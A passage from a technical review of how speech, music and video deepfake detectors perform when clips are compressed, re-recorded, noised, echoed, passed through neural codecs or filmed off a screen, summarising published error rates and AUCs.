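The lower ten bands still hold their evidence, but the detector may not be able to use it. Many speech detectors take the logarithm of each band's energy, then combine the results into a few summary numbers called cepstral coefficients, each a weighted sum over all the bands. The logarithm of a near-zero energy is a large negative number, so the ten empty bands shift every coefficient. A classifier trained on full-range speech then receives values unlike those in its training data, even for sounds that the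 phone line carried well. Retraining on phone-quality speech could correct this mismatch, but it could not restore the evidence lost with the top ten bands.

Compression may not wipe out all the high-frequency evidence in video. Le and colleagues blame the loss of this evidence for their detector's collapse, and Aliyev and Rustamov begin from the same idea. But when Aliyev and Rustamov scored clips with only the part of their model that uses frequency features, its AUC at CRF 40 was 0.853, so some of the evidence it used had evidently survived heavy compression. They didn't train a matching network on ordinary pixels, so that evidence may not have been specifically a frequency trace.

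Other traces hold up quite well under moderate compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector that measures how badly a model reconstructs a clip. Its average AUC hardly changed with compression on one test collection and stayed above 92% at CRF 28 on another.

Even when evidence of manipulation survives degradation, a clean-trained network may focus on the wrong part of the image. Le-Phan and colleagues measured the similarity between the network's internal representations of each degraded image and its original, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. For a model trained without degraded images, the similarity fell below 0.3 midway up their severity scale, and the model's attention spread from the face into the background. Its AUC under combined blur, noise and compression was below 0.60,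 compared with about 0.70 for their ensemble, which was trained on degraded images. The ensemble also had more components, so the difference can't be attributed to training alone.

### Quality as a shortcut

A detector learns whatever separates real from fake in its training set, which is sometimes file quality. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes an early case in research on generated images, where the real images were stored as lossless PNGs and the generated ones as JPEGs. Detectors scored very well by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

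Whether degradation causes false alarms or missed fakes depends on the training set. If the fakes in training were of lower quality than the genuine clips, the detector treats poor quality as a sign of fakery. Compressing a genuine clip then raises its fakeness score, and the detector wrongly flags a person on a bad connection. If the genuine clips were of lower quality, for instance because they came from old uploads while the fakes came straight from a generator, the detector treats poor quality as a sign of authenticity. Compressing a fake then lowers its fakeness score, and the detector misses it.

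Rössler and colleagues found that detectors mistook both genuine images for fakes and fakes for genuine images. They built a separate benchmark by repeatedly resizing and compressing videos with settings that entrants didn't know. One detector, based on work by Cozzolino and others, correctly classified only 33% of the genuine images but 83% to 85% of the fakes. MesoNet correctly classified 82% of the genuine images and 49% to 70% of the fakes. Each entry was the best of the versions trained at different quality levels, so neither the network nor the training quality alone explains the difference.

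Detectors with the same architecture can also make different kinds of errors. The XceptionNet in the paper correctly classified 80% of the benchmark's genuine images, but an Xception model that Rössler (2019) submitted later, trained on heavily compressed video, correctly classified only 52%. The later model caught 81% to 96% of the fakes, depending on the method. An operator who judged the models only by the share of fakes they caught would prefer the later one, although it flagged nearly half of the genuine images.

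Differences in how real and generated videos are stored do not always become shortcuts. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* also describes a deliberate attempt to create one by compressing genuine videos with an older codec, MPEG-4 Part 2, and generated ones with H.264. Of the several common networks trained on these videos, only X3D showed a noticeable effect. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of generated and real political video, reports a similar check. The researchers shrank 924 real clips and re-encoded them once with H.264, as if the clips had come from a generator, and no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. Whether a quality difference misleads a detector should be measured for each model and dataset.

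### Which acoustic features survive?

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, examined individual features of speech instead of whole detectors. They described each recording with 36 numbers, in four groups:

- eight measures of formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth
- 21 cepstral coefficients of two types
- seven measures of prosody, such as pitch, energy and duration

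They compared genuine and fake speech in the clean ASVspoof 2019 training set. With more than 25,000 recordings, almost any difference is statistically significant, and 33 of the 36 features differed significantly. The researchers therefore also required a large difference, defined as a value of 2 × AUC − 1 above 0.5. Only four features met this requirement, and all four described the first formant, the lowest resonance, which depends largely on how the mouth opens. Its average frequency was 666 hertz in genuine speech and 553 hertz in fakes. This feature scored 0.71, so a random genuine clip had a higher value than a random fake about 85% of the time. The four features are largely redundant, since a single combination of them accounts for 79% of their variation.

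Sukhdeve and colleagues then trained one classifier on the four formant features and another on all 36, using only clean speech. They also trained AASIST, the raw-waveform network described earlier, on the same data. They tested all three on the telephone part of ASVspoof 2021, which has 181,566 recordings divided equally among seven conditions. The figures are equal error rates in per cent.

| Condition | AASIST | Four formant features | All 36 features |
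|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 23.7 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| G.722, internet calls | 26.0 | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Opus, internet calls | 36.8 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| A-law, landline | 23.9 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| μ-law, landline | 24.5 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| GSM, mobile | 35.8 | 22.3 | 24.1 |
| Public telephone network | 46.7 | 21.6 | 31.1 |

The formant classifier's error rate varies by only 3.4 points across the conditions. The 36-feature classifier does better on all three conditions that keep the full frequency range and worse on all four that remove frequencies above 4,000 hertz. AASIST performs only slightly better than chance on calls that went through the public telephone network.

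In the no-codec row, AASIST has a higher error rate than the 1.73% it had on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the increase to synthesis systems absent from its training data, but the 2019 and 2021 evaluation sets contain the same thirteen unseen systems, so something else must be responsible. The differences between rows in the AASIST column are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

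They also retrained on speech that had been through several codecs. The 36-feature classifier's spread across conditions shrank from 13 points to about two, which suggests that most of the variation had come from mismatch between the training and test audio. Some of those codecs were also in the test, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle unfamiliar ones. The formant classifier did not improve with the same retraining (22.9% overall before, 23.1% after), apparently because it had no mismatch left to correct.

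A stable error rate above 20% is far too high for screening calls, and the researchers suggest using the formant features as evidence an examiner can explain alongside a better detector's score. The features also depend heavily on which system made the fake. For one of the six systems in the training set, the average first formant was 660 hertz, almost the same as in genuine speech. An adversary could evade this classifier by choosing a similar generator, without using a codec to degrade the audio.

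Formant values change in transmission. Sukhdeve and colleagues compressed the same recordings in several ways and measured how far each feature moved, as a share of the original gap between genuine and fake speech. MP3 and AAC shifted most features by 1% to 10% of the gap, and the G.711 landline codecs by 13% to 51%. Converting speech to 8,000 samples per second and back, without a codec, shifted the average first formant by about 29%, apparently also a share of that gap. The first formant lies far below 4,000 hertz, but the software that estimates it fits several resonances at once over a range up to 5,500 hertz, and losing the frequencies above 4,000 hertz probably disturbs the fit. The features still separate genuine from fake speech mainly because the original gap was large.

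### Margin and reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues express the comparison between a gap and a shift as an exact condition for a single clip. The margin of a flagged fake is how far its score is above the threshold. The adversary's reach is the most that any allowed change can lower that score.

The adversary can lower a fake's score by at most the reach, so the detector still flags the fake if its margin is at least as large as the reach. If the margin is smaller, some allowed change gets the fake through. For framing, the margin of a genuine clip is the distance from its score up to the threshold, and the reach is the largest rise that an allowed change can produce. The adversary cannot get the clip flagged if its margin is strictly larger than the reach. Equality is not enough, because the detector flags a clip that scores exactly at the threshold.

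Suppose the threshold is 0.55 and a fake scores 0.80, a margin of 0.25. Testers allow three changes and measure the score after each.

| Change | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Re-recording | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Phone codec | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The reach is 0.22, so the detector still flags the fake whatever the adversary picks. If the testers also allow re-recording followed by the phone codec, and the score after both is 0.49, the reach grows to 0.31 and the detector misses the fake. The testers had to measure the combined drop because adding the separate drops would have given 0.40.

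The per-clip miss rate from the previous section is the share of fakes that the detector already missed or whose margin is smaller than the reach. Trying every allowed change gives the exact reach, but Cakiroglu and colleagues apply the condition to small changes in pixel values, which are too numerous to try. A search then gives only a lower bound on the reach, and the detector could still miss a fake it caught throughout the search if an adversary used a change that the search didn't try.

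Moving the threshold can't increase the margin for both fake and genuine clips. Lowering it by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the margin of every flagged fake and takes 0.1 from the margin of every genuine clip below it, so it becomes harder to pass off a fake as genuine but easier to get a genuine clip flagged. To protect both, a developer has to push the scores of genuine and fake clips further apart or reduce how far a degradation can move them.

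## How do speech detectors perform on degraded audio?

Mild noise or high-bitrate MP3 compression raises a good speech detector's error rate by a percentage point or two, while re-recording, strong echo and some neural codecs can leave it little better than guessing. Most published figures are equal error rates from tests that degraded both genuine and fake clips. These rates measure how well the detector still separates the two groups. When an adversary degrades only the fakes, the more relevant measure is the share of fakes missed at the threshold already in use. A few experiments measured genuine and fake clips separately.

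### Re-recording

Müller and colleagues played 240 genuine and 240 fake clips through each of their 109 loudspeaker-microphone pairs. The clips were in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and the fakes came from four text-to-speech systems (Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS). The resulting dataset, ReplayDF, contains 132.5 hours of audio.

Six public detectors all did worse on re-recorded clips than on the originals. The best of them, W2V2-AASIST, which puts an AASIST back end on a wav2vec 2.0 front end, went from an equal error rate (EER) of 10.6% to 24.8%. That design was then retrained on each of five datasets, three times per dataset. The most accurate version was trained on the Open Dataset of Synthetic Speech (ODSS), and its EER rose from 4.7% on the originals to 18.2% on the re-recordings.

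For the ODSS version they also reported the percentage of each kind of clip that it classified correctly at a fixed threshold.

| Clips | Original | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after training with room responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark fakes | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS fakes | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| XTTS v1.1 fakes | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 fakes | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Genuine speech | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

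Each system supplied the same number of fakes, so the detector missed about 9% of fakes overall before re-recording and 45% after. It wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine clips in both cases. The 18.2% EER understates how many fakes an operator would miss by keeping the old threshold. Lowering the threshold to the EER point would reduce missed fakes to about 18%, but the detector would then wrongly flag about 18% of genuine recordings.

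The detector tended to be less accurate on setups that sounded worse, but sound quality was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Listeners rated genuine clips from each setup on a scale of 1 to 5, and a program called PESQ compared recordings with their originals. The detector's accuracy had a correlation of 0.42 with the listeners' ratings and 0.51 with PESQ, which means that straight-line relationships with these measures account for 18% and 26% of the variation in accuracy between setups.

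To test whether background noise could explain the losses, Müller and colleagues added synthetic noise to the original clips at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 to 40 decibels. Accuracy on each system's fakes changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 points, and accuracy on genuine speech did not change. They concluded that re-recording removes traces the detector relies on rather than merely burying them in noise. But the test covers only mild noise, since even at 15 decibels the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise.

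The steady 2% false-alarm rate is for the model trained on ODSS. Models trained on some other datasets, including ASVspoof 2019, had learned to associate poor sound quality with fakes, and Müller and colleagues say that these models classified practically all of ReplayDF as fake. The ASVspoof 2019 model classified 55% of the re-recorded clips correctly, compared with the 50% it would get by always answering "fake", since half the clips are genuine. Its EER of 34.7% means that its scores still partly separated genuine clips from fake ones, so much of the problem was a badly placed threshold.

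#### Training with room responses

A room impulse response records how a loudspeaker, room and microphone together change a very short sound. Applying it to a clean clip simulates playing and re-recording the clip with that setup. When Müller and colleagues trained the ODSS version on clips altered this way, its EER on ReplayDF fell from 18.2% to about 11%, and the share of re-recorded fakes it missed fell from 45% to 32%.

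But the impulse responses came from ReplayDF itself, so the detector had trained on simulations of the same setups used to test it. A defender won't have measured the adversary's loudspeaker and room, so the error on unfamiliar equipment would probably be higher than 11%. Much error remained even when the detector had trained on the simulated test setups, perhaps partly because an impulse response leaves out the loudspeaker's own distortion and any background noise.

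A later study, *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that detectors do worse with unfamiliar equipment. The study re-recorded about 185,000 synthetic Chinese clips through 90 pairs of devices. Its detector judges separately whether a voice is synthetic and whether someone has replayed it. The detector correctly labelled 97% of re-recorded fakes when only the speech generator was unfamiliar, 83% when only the devices were, and 74% when both were.

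Detection was harder still when the training and test recordings came from different collections. When He and colleagues trained the same design on EchoFake, a replay collection (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025), and tested it on ReplayDF, it got an F1 score of 40% on re-recorded fakes and 38% on re-recorded genuine speech. F1 falls both when a detector misses clips in a class and when it wrongly puts other clips in that class. The earlier detectors in the comparison scored at most 26% on the fakes and 8% on the genuine speech.

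The error rates in these two papers are not comparable with Müller's, because the papers count a replayed genuine recording as an attack, while ReplayDF counts it as genuine. A detector that merely recognises the sound of a loudspeaker would therefore do well in the two papers' tests and badly on ReplayDF. Counting replays as attacks makes sense for a bank, since a fraudster may play back the customer's own recorded voice.

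### Noise and echo

In January 2024, about 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primaries. The security company Pindrop judged that the voice probably came from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. ElevenLabs audio usually sounds very clean, but this call was noisy, so Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Audio Spoof Detection Robust to Laundering Attacks?*, suspect that somebody added noise to get past detectors. Altering a fake to hide its origin is usually called "laundering". The noise could also have had an innocent cause, and nobody seems to have established which it was.

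In an earlier study, *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023) tested mild laundering on detectors built to recognise clones of one woman's voice. They left a quarter of the clips unaltered and added noise, AAC compression, or both to the rest. The noise was never stronger than 10 decibels and the AAC bitrate never lower than 64 kilobits per second. On clones from three sources, laundering raised the EER of a linear classifier using features from a speaker-identification network from 3.6% to 13.2%. The EER of one using general statistics of the spectrum rose from 15.9% to 28.2%. A third, using hand-designed measures of pauses and loudness, was close to guessing even before laundering.

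Ali and colleagues trained seven detectors on clean ASVspoof 2019 speech and tested them on altered copies of its evaluation set. The changes included five kinds of added noise and three strengths of simulated reverberation. The table gives EERs in per cent for three of the detectors. Babble is the sound of about a hundred people talking in a canteen, and the reverberation time is how long an echo takes to fall by 60 decibels.

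| Condition | AASIST | RawNet2 | OC-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Babble, 20 dB | 2.3 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Babble, 10 dB | 17.7 | 8.4 | 19.2 |
| Babble, 0 dB | 33.4 | 27.0 | 34.3 |
| Reverberation, 0.3 seconds | 36.4 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Reverberation, 0.6 seconds | 55.3 | 41.5 | 15.1 |
| Reverberation, 0.9 seconds | 58.9 | 43.0 | 22.0 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, AASIST's error rose very little, in line with Müller's result for mild noise. At 10 decibels, its error was more than twenty times its error on clean audio. The type of noise also matters, since the rumble inside a moving car at 10 decibels raised AASIST's error only to 5.5%.

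Simulated echo harmed AASIST and RawNet2 more than noise did. AASIST fell from best of the seven detectors on clean speech to worst at the two longer reverberation times. OC-Softmax, which draws a tight boundary around genuine speech and treats anything outside it as fake, was mediocre on clean speech but held up best under echo. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to give reverberant genuine clips higher scores than reverberant fakes. Reversing its answers would then help, but an operator without labelled clips could not know that.

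Ali and colleagues conclude that detectors that work directly on the waveform, such as AASIST and RawNet2, generally do better on laundered speech, but their reverberation results contradict this. They simulated the reverberation for a single room with fixed positions, so the exact figures may not carry over to real rooms, though the losses on ReplayDF are consistent with them. Speech laundered in this way has since been used as training data too, as in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024).

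Newer detectors still have trouble with noise. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) reports that no detector it tested had an EER below 29% on Russian speech with added noise and no compression. Arena-1B, a large model, had the lowest EER of any detector on speech compressed with the AMR mobile codec (13.3%), but its EER on noisy speech was 44.6%. Good results on clean speech or on one kind of degradation evidently don't guarantee good results on another kind.

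### Phone lines and shared files

Liu and colleagues report that the detectors entered for the ASVspoof 2021 telephone task were robust to the new encoding and transmission effects. But in the experiment by Sukhdeve and colleagues described earlier, AASIST's EER rose from 23.7% without a codec to 46.7% through the public phone network, on the same test set.

Preparation probably explains most of the difference. Sukhdeve's AASIST was trained only on clean speech. Entrants in the challenge had no phone recordings to train on either, but the rules let them approximate phone audio with compression software, noise samples and impulse responses. The organisers gave every condition the same mixture of speakers and synthesis systems, so a difference between conditions reflects the channel alone.

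In the task that imitates clips posted online, the detectors coped fairly well with compression and badly with speech from unfamiliar source collections.

Bitrate largely decides how much harm an ordinary codec does. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed each clip of a collection called Fake-or-Real with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random. XLS-R-2B, a large self-supervised detector, had these EERs:

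| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | EER (%) |
|---|---|
| Original file | 1.0 |
| 96 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 35.7 |

ASVspoof 5 widened the list to twelve conditions. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, they are uncompressed speech, Opus, AMR, Speex, the neural codec EnCodec, MP3, M4A, MP3 followed by EnCodec, three codecs at telephone bandwidth, and transmission through real telephone and Bluetooth devices. The conditions with EnCodec were the hardest. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) gives results for several models, one of which had an EER of 0.6% on uncompressed speech, 0.7% after MP3, 12.1% after EnCodec, and 16.3% after MP3 followed by EnCodec. MP3 therefore added about four percentage points when applied before EnCodec, compared with 0.1 when applied alone.

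*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) traces the errors of its own ASVspoof 5 models to compressed genuine speech, which they flagged as fake, while they identified the fakes of every synthesis system almost perfectly. (It describes the genuine clips as the only compressed ones, whereas the ARCAS paper has every kind of attack under all twelve conditions.)

Detectors have since closed much of the gap on this benchmark. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports EERs between 2.9% and 4.5% for all eleven codec and device conditions. EERs varied much more across synthesis systems, from 0.5% to 7.7%. The ARCAS developers claim 0.28% on EnCodec and 0.35% on MP3 followed by EnCodec. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they agree with the other paper in showing improvement. However, EnCodec is publicly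 available and is only one of many codecs.

### Neural codecs

Some neural codecs compress ordinary speech for slow connections. Others form the last stage of modern speech generators, where a language model predicts a sequence of codes and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. Many of those generators are proprietary, so researchers often create training examples by passing genuine speech through a codec and labeling the result fake. A detector trained this way may learn to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery, although a voice-messaging app can leave similar traces on a real person's speech.

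Abdullah and colleagues tested that possibility with a collection they call ANC-Spoof. They passed every clip, genuine and fake, from three existing benchmarks through seven neural codecs and kept the original labels. The benchmarks were ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild (clips of public figures found online) and Fake-or-Real. They evaluated seven published detectors. The table gives EERs in per cent for four of them, first on the original clips and then averaged over the seven codecs. Only MMS-300M and XLS-R-2B had been trained on codec-made fakes.

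| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8 → 7.5 | 43.0 → 38.3 | 44.1 → 24.1 |
| XLS-R-SLS | 0.2 → 6.2 | 7.5 → 25.4 | 10.2 → 38.6 |
| MMS-300M | 0.7 → 29.5 | 2.5 → 38.4 | 2.3 → 28.5 |
| XLS-R-2B | 0.2 → 30.2 | 1.3 → 27.8 | 1.0 → 51.2 |

Abdullah and colleagues call the detectors trained on codec-made fakes the most vulnerable. The results on ASVspoof 2019 clearly support this, with errors of about 30% for those detectors and 6% to 8% for the rest. On the other two benchmarks, they were not consistently worse than the rest after compression. On Fake-or-Real, XLS-R-SLS had an error of 38.6% after compression and MMS-300M had 28.5%. AASIST improved there, but it had been close to guessing on the original clips.

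Part of the extra harm compared with MP3 may come from BigCodec's low bitrate rather than from the use of a neural network. BigCodec, one of the seven codecs, runs at around one kilobit per second, far below the lowest MP3 setting in the study.

To make detection more robust to neural compression, PCL-NET is trained on each clip in both its original and compressed form, with a penalty when its internal representations of the two differ. Its reported average equal error rate under neural compression was about 12.8%, against 28.7% for seven published detectors. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained only on uncompressed speech, which averaged 24.1%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the Fake-or-Real dataset, where the error fell from 41.9% to 9.8%. On the In-the-Wild dataset, the error under compression barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.4%, and the error on uncompressed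 clips rose from 8.3% to 18.0%.

PCL-NET also performs poorly when codec traces do indicate a fake. On one collection of speech from codec-based generators, its EER was 31.3%, compared with 21.8% for the network trained only on uncompressed speech and 3.7% for XLS-R-2B. On another collection, PCL-NET's EER was 23.1% and XLS-R-2B's was 3.6%. A model that learns to ignore codec traces loses a cue for detecting speech from generators that end in a codec, so some conflict between robustness to compression and detection of such speech seems hard to avoid.

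### Which clips does a codec harm?

ANC-Spoof reports only equal error rates (EERs), so the claim that compressed genuine speech gets flagged as fake is an inference. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured this effect with a "mixed-pair" protocol, computing the EER three times and changing which clips had been through the codec each time.

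| Test | Genuine clips | Fakes | A high error indicates that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EER | compressed | compressed | the detector can't separate the two after compression |
| H1 | compressed | clean | the codec makes genuine speech look fake |
| H2 | clean | compressed | the codec makes fakes look genuine |

Suppose a detector scores genuine clips at about 0.2 and fakes at about 0.8, and a codec raises the genuine clips' scores to 0.8 without changing the fakes' scores. The full EER and H1 are then both about 50%, and H2 is zero. If the codec instead lowered the fakes' scores to 0.2, the full EER would still be about 50%, but H1 would be zero and H2 about 50%. Each of the three figures uses its own best threshold, so H1 and H2 need not add up to the full EER.

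H2 corresponds to an adversary who compresses only the fakes. H1 corresponds to a genuine speaker on a slow connection, or to someone trying to get real footage flagged.

Kim and colleagues applied the protocol to ASVspoof 2019 clips. With the codecs DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates, AASIST had a high H1 and a low H2, meaning that compression made genuine speech look synthetic while fakes still looked fake. X-Codec, which also tries to preserve the meaning of the speech, showed the opposite pattern, doing more to hide fakes. The full EER doesn't separate these cases, although the first mostly harms innocent speakers and the second mostly helps adversaries.

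Kim and colleagues then examined the 160 numbers AASIST uses to represent a clip, measuring each clip's position along the line from the average clean genuine clip to the average clean fake. Compression with the DAC codec at half a kilobit per second moved genuine speech nearly all the way to the fake end and hardly shifted the fakes. They warn that a low H2 doesn't prove that the original traces of synthesis survived, because the codec may have left its own marks that look like synthesis.

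The repair they propose changes the codec instead of the detector. They froze DAC, inserted small trainable modules amounting to 1.75% of its size, and penalised the result whenever a frozen copy of AASIST misjudged the decompressed speech. The file format and bitrate stay the same, and sound quality was about equal to that of a version trained for quality alone. These are the full EERs at half a kilobit per second:

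| Detector | DAC | Modified DAC |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 63.5 | 13.7 |
| AASIST-L | 45.9 | 14.8 |
| RawNet2 | 25.7 | 13.2 |

The gains carried over to two detectors not used in training, though one of them, AASIST-L, is a smaller version of AASIST. Error rates of 13% to 15% are still many times AASIST's 0.8% on clean speech. Because the training used the true labels, the modules may have learned to mark fakes as well as preserve existing evidence, which would make the codec partly a detector. The repair helps honest callers whose service adopts it, but it doesn't help detect fakes from an adversary who uses another codec.

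### Music

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2024), in *Detecting Music Deepfakes Is Easy but Actually Hard*, made fakes by passing genuine tracks through the kinds of decoders that music generators use. Because the fakes kept the music and bitrate of the originals, their detector could not use genre or file format to tell them apart. It classified 99.8% of tracks correctly.

They then altered the tracks without retraining the detector. After a pitch shift of up to two semitones, it caught only 1% to 3% of the fakes made with EnCodec and DAC, but still caught over 96% of those made with two other decoders. After re-encoding with Opus, it caught 8% to 15% of the EnCodec and DAC fakes. White noise reduced detection of every kind of fake. Throughout, the detector classified more than 99% of genuine tracks correctly, so it seems to detect traces of particular decoders and to label a track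 genuine when it finds none. Reverberation had little effect, although it was very damaging in Ali's speech tests, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

Afchar and colleagues restored the accuracy by training further on the same alterations, but they stress that there will always be an alteration the developers didn't anticipate. Their fakes are genuine recordings that have been through a neural codec, and in later work on speech, Abdullah and colleagues blame this kind of training data for false alarms. A detector trained this way would presumably flag a genuine song that somebody had compressed with EnCodec. Afchar's tests of genuine tracks used only MP3, AAC and Opus, so they would not have revealed the problem.

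### Errors before and after

Figures are equal error rates in per cent unless the row states otherwise.

| Degradation | Detector | Test clips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-recording, 109 setups | W2V2-AASIST | ReplayDF | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| The same, share of fakes missed | W2V2-AASIST | ReplayDF | 9 | 45 |
| Noise and AAC, mild | Linear classifier, learned features | One speaker and her clones | 3.6 | 13.2 |
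| Babble noise, 20 dB | AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Babble noise, 0 dB | AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 33.4 |
| Simulated reverberation, 0.9 seconds | AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 58.9 |
| Public phone network | AASIST | ASVspoof 2021 | 23.7 | 46.7 |
| MP3, then EnCodec | Model from *Unmasking Deepfakes* | ASVspoof 5 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Seven neural codecs, average | XLS-R-2B | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2 | 30.2 |
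| DAC, half a kilobit per second | AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 63.5 |
| Pitch shift, share of all tracks misjudged | Deezer's music detector | Genuine and re-synthesised music | 0.2 | 33.4 |

The rows can't be used to rank the degradations because the detectors, clips and degradation strengths all differ. The AASIST rows on ASVspoof 2019 are the most comparable, although the 0.8% beside DAC is Ali's figure for clean audio, not one from Kim's experiment. The phone row begins at 23.7% because AASIST already did badly on the uncompressed 2021 clips. In the row for mild noise and AAC, a quarter of the "after" clips had no degradation, which makes the result look better than it would if all of them had been degraded.

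Every equal error rate in the table uses a threshold chosen after the degradation, and in every row the genuine clips changed along with the fakes. ReplayDF's share of missed fakes uses a fixed threshold, so it is the closest figure here to what an adversary would gain by degrading only the fakes.

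## How do video detectors perform on degraded footage?

Visual detectors trained on compressed video usually cope with changes in brightness or contrast. Noise, heavy downscaling, strong blur and refilming from a screen do much more damage, and some detectors fall below chance when someone alters only the fakes. Most of the tests alter genuine and fake clips alike and report AUC, so they don't show how many fakes an operator would miss. The AUCs below are percentages, and 50 is chance.

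### One distortion at a time

Meta's Deepfake Detection Challenge, launched in 2019, mixed distorted videos into its test set. The five winners had losses between 0.4279 and 0.4371. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, argue that removing a few fakes could have changed their ranking.

A framework developed at EPFL in Lausanne makes a full copy of the test set for every distortion at every strength. A detector trained without any of these distortions scores each copy, and the framework reports both the individual results and their average. The first version, for images only, appeared in Lu, Luo and Ebrahimi (2022), *A Novel Framework for Assessment of Learning-based Detectors in Realistic Conditions*.

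The table gives AUCs for XceptionNet on still images. One copy was trained and tested on raw FaceForensics++ video, the other on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps.

| Change to the test images | FaceForensics++, raw | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 54.2 | 97.8 |
| Blur, strongest setting | 50.7 | 79.9 |
| Noise, strongest setting | 50.4 | 52.5 |
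| Shrunk fourfold and enlarged again | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| Shrunk sixteenfold and enlarged again | 50.5 | 63.0 |

Most people would not notice JPEG compression at quality 95, but it lowered the raw-trained network's score by 23 points. CapsuleNet, a smaller detector trained on the same raw images, lost about one point at that setting, though its score fell to 76.5 at quality 60. JPEG compression barely affected the Celeb-DF network, so a detector's sensitivity to compression depends a great deal on its training files. Neither the raw-trained network nor the Celeb-DF network performed well under strong noise.

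Neural compression methods varied in how much they hurt detection. One reduced both detectors to near chance at every quality setting, while another, HiFiC, did less harm than ordinary JPEG, even at extremely low bitrates. Neural speech codecs varied similarly, so knowing that someone used a neural codec is little help in predicting the damage.

Lu and Ebrahimi's *Impact of Video Processing Operations in Deepfake Detection* (2023) reports results for three detectors under twelve conditions. Two of the detectors make a useful comparison because they were trained differently. XceptionNet was trained on lightly compressed video. SBI, short for self-blended images, was trained using only genuine video, with fakes generated by blending a face with an altered copy of itself so that the detector learns to recognize the seams.

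| Change to the test video | XceptionNet | SBI |
|---|---|---|
| Light compression | 98.3 | 90.4 |
| Heavy compression | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Lower brightness | 96.7 | 86.5 |
| Upside down | 66.8 | 79.3 |
| Half resolution | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| Quarter resolution | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| Noise | 51.0 | 71.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 84.7 | 81.3 |

XceptionNet has the better average, but it performs at chance under noise, whereas SBI's lowest figure is 63.6. SBI would be the safer choice against an adversary who always picks the most damaging condition on this list. Several mild changes on the list, such as a vintage filter and a mirror image, raise XceptionNet's average.

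Training on heavily compressed video instead lowered XceptionNet's average to 75.2 and left its score under noise at 51.7. The results are from 2023 and cover detectors published between 2019 and 2022.

### Filming a screen

People who can't download a video often film it with a phone. For example, a fake address in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law spread on X as phone footage of a television screen. Interference between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's sensor grid adds moiré, a pattern of wavy or coloured bands, to the recording.

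In *Through the Lens*, Tariq, Heo and colleagues (2025) played 401 genuine and 401 fake clips from five public datasets on four monitors and filmed them with two phones, with the lights on and off. This produced 12,832 recordings, about 36 hours of video. They then ran 15 published detectors with their original weights.

On average, the detectors lost 9.5 points of AUC on the iPhone recordings and 12.0 on the Samsung recordings. The widely quoted 25.4% is the largest drop in AUC points for any detector on either phone, although the paper's conclusion calls it accuracy. When the results are split by monitor, FTCN, a detector that looks for inconsistencies over time, had the largest losses, falling from 90.2 on the original videos to 65.3 on one monitor. CCViT, the best detector on the originals, fell from 95.0 to between 82 and 86. Two older LED monitors with coarse pixels caused the largest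 losses, while room lighting changed the results by only about a point.

Some detectors looked robust because they had little to lose. Capsule-Forensics dropped 2.2 points on average, from an AUC of 71.3.

Using software to remove moiré made detection worse. Tariq and colleagues tested eleven detectors with five versions of this software. The table shows AUCs for some of the detectors, with the last column averaged over the five versions.

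| Detector | Original | Filmed off a screen | Filmed, moiré removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCViT | 95.0 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| LipForensics | 90.6 | 83.3 | 67.3 |
| SBI | 88.8 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| MAT | 87.0 | 75.2 | 66.9 |
| XceptionNet, trained on light compression | 86.5 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
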